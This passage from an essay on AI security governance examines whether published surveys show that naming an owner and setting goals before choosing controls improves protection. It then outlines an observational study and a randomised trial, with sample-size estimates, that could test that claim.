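The published results say almost nothing about security goals. Jeff Brown, an adviser at IANS, calls the lack of a defined risk appetite the most common governance gap, but he bases this on professional experience, not a survey. Even if the surveys established that ownership helps, they would not show whether agreeing on security goals adds any benefit.

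### Whether any of these surveys recorded the order

None of the published findings compares organisations by the order in which they settled ownership, set goals and chose controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, IANS and the SANS Institute asked about the situation at the time of the survey. ISACA and IBM repeat their questions each year, which tracks the average but not the steps an individual company took. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser lists the topics of the survey with Yu: the assets at risk, the controls for them, who decides, and where the controls come from.

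Some of the reports nevertheless draw conclusions about order. IANS says AI deployment came first and governance had to follow. That is plausible, but the 113 CISOs' answers only show that policies are now more common than technical controls. Bromiley writes that organisations that deployed AI quickly are "paying for that sequencing now". The evidence is that 59% of practitioners recommended aligning AI with security strategy and business goals, which doesn't show what their companies did.

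The same SANS publication quotes Chris Cochran, who works on AI security at the institute, recommending that companies name an owner, list their AI tools, write a one-page policy, brief the team and reassess after 90 days. He says this moves most organisations from the first to the second stage of governance within a quarter. But those stages measure governance, so reaching the second doesn't show that a company has become harder to attack.

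A survey at a single point in time can miss whether an organisation named an owner for AI security before or after choosing controls. Suppose one insurer names an owner in January and restricts its chatbot's access in February. Another buys a filter in January, leaks customer records in February and names an owner in March. In an April survey, both would report having an owner and controls.

The second insurer also shows how a breach can lead a company to assign ownership. In IBM's original research, 64% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their breach, and more than half planned to invest in AI security and governance tools. If breached companies then improve their governance, a later survey could find that well-governed companies have suffered more breaches. This would make ownership look less useful than it is. Company wealth and overly optimistic survey answers would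 have the opposite effect, and nobody can tell from the current data which bias is larger.

Company size may matter less for ownership than for policies or training. In the figures Hinton reported in October, large companies were at least as likely as small ones to lack an executive accountable for AI governance. But that doesn't rule out differences in budget between companies of the same size.

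### A study that could test the claim

Researchers could follow AI systems from the day a company approves the project. They should track individual systems rather than whole companies, because a company might name an owner for its chatbot but not for its e-mail assistant. They would also need to use documents to date when someone took charge of each system, since people's memories of who was in charge may change after an incident.

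| What to record | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| When someone became the accountable owner | The message or minutes giving that person power to refuse a launch |
| When the owner agreed the security goals | The first dated version, and every later change |
| When the company chose each control and switched it on | Purchase orders and software change logs |
| Incidents and their cost | Incident records, customers' complaints and suppliers' notices |
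| How well the system resists attack | The same tests by outside testers every three months |
| How quickly the company can stop the system | Unannounced drills |

The tests and drills matter because companies don't notice every incident. An owner who insists on good monitoring will find leaks that another company misses, so counting only known incidents could make the better-protected company look worse.

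The researchers would also need to record each company's size, security budget and staffing, and what its AI system can do. A chatbot that can pay refunds is a more attractive target than one that answers questions about opening hours, and a company may also name an owner for it sooner.

They should then compare the weeks each system had an owner with the weeks it had none. If a system leaks records in its tenth week and gets an owner in its eleventh, the leak belongs to the period without an owner. Classifying the system by its year-end status would wrongly record the leak as happening under an owner.

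Following the same organisations over time is feasible. In May 2026, 456 of the 602 organisations in IBM's study (76%) answered further questions. But the new study would have to be larger. Suppose 10% of systems whose controls were chosen first have a serious incident within a year, compared with 5% of those whose ownership was settled first. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 435 systems in each group. If a quarter dropped out, they would have to recruit about 1,150 systems in total.

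A study that counts failed tests needs fewer systems than one that counts serious incidents, because failed tests are more common. If 40% of systems failed the outside testers' attacks when controls came first and 25% failed when ownership came first, about 150 systems in each group would be enough. Both estimates assume that the systems are independent, so the study would need more systems if many belonged to the same company.

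Even a careful study of this kind couldn't rule out every common cause. Companies that name an owner early may be better run in ways that nobody thinks to measure. A randomised trial would deal with this. Organisations planning many AI systems could assign each project to one of three groups by lot:

- The team names an owner and agrees on goals before choosing controls.
- The team names an owner at once but chooses controls without written goals.
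- The team chooses controls from a catalogue and settles ownership and goals eight weeks later.

Comparing the first two groups would show whether setting goals as well as ownership improves protection. Every team would install the basic protections immediately, and no system would go live until the trial ended, so the experiment wouldn't put customers at risk. The outside testers wouldn't know which group a system belonged to.

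The trial should also measure what each team spent and how long it took to be ready for launch. If the teams that started with a catalogue passed the tests as often as the others, without spending more or taking longer, there would be little reason to insist that teams with similar systems settle ownership and goals first.
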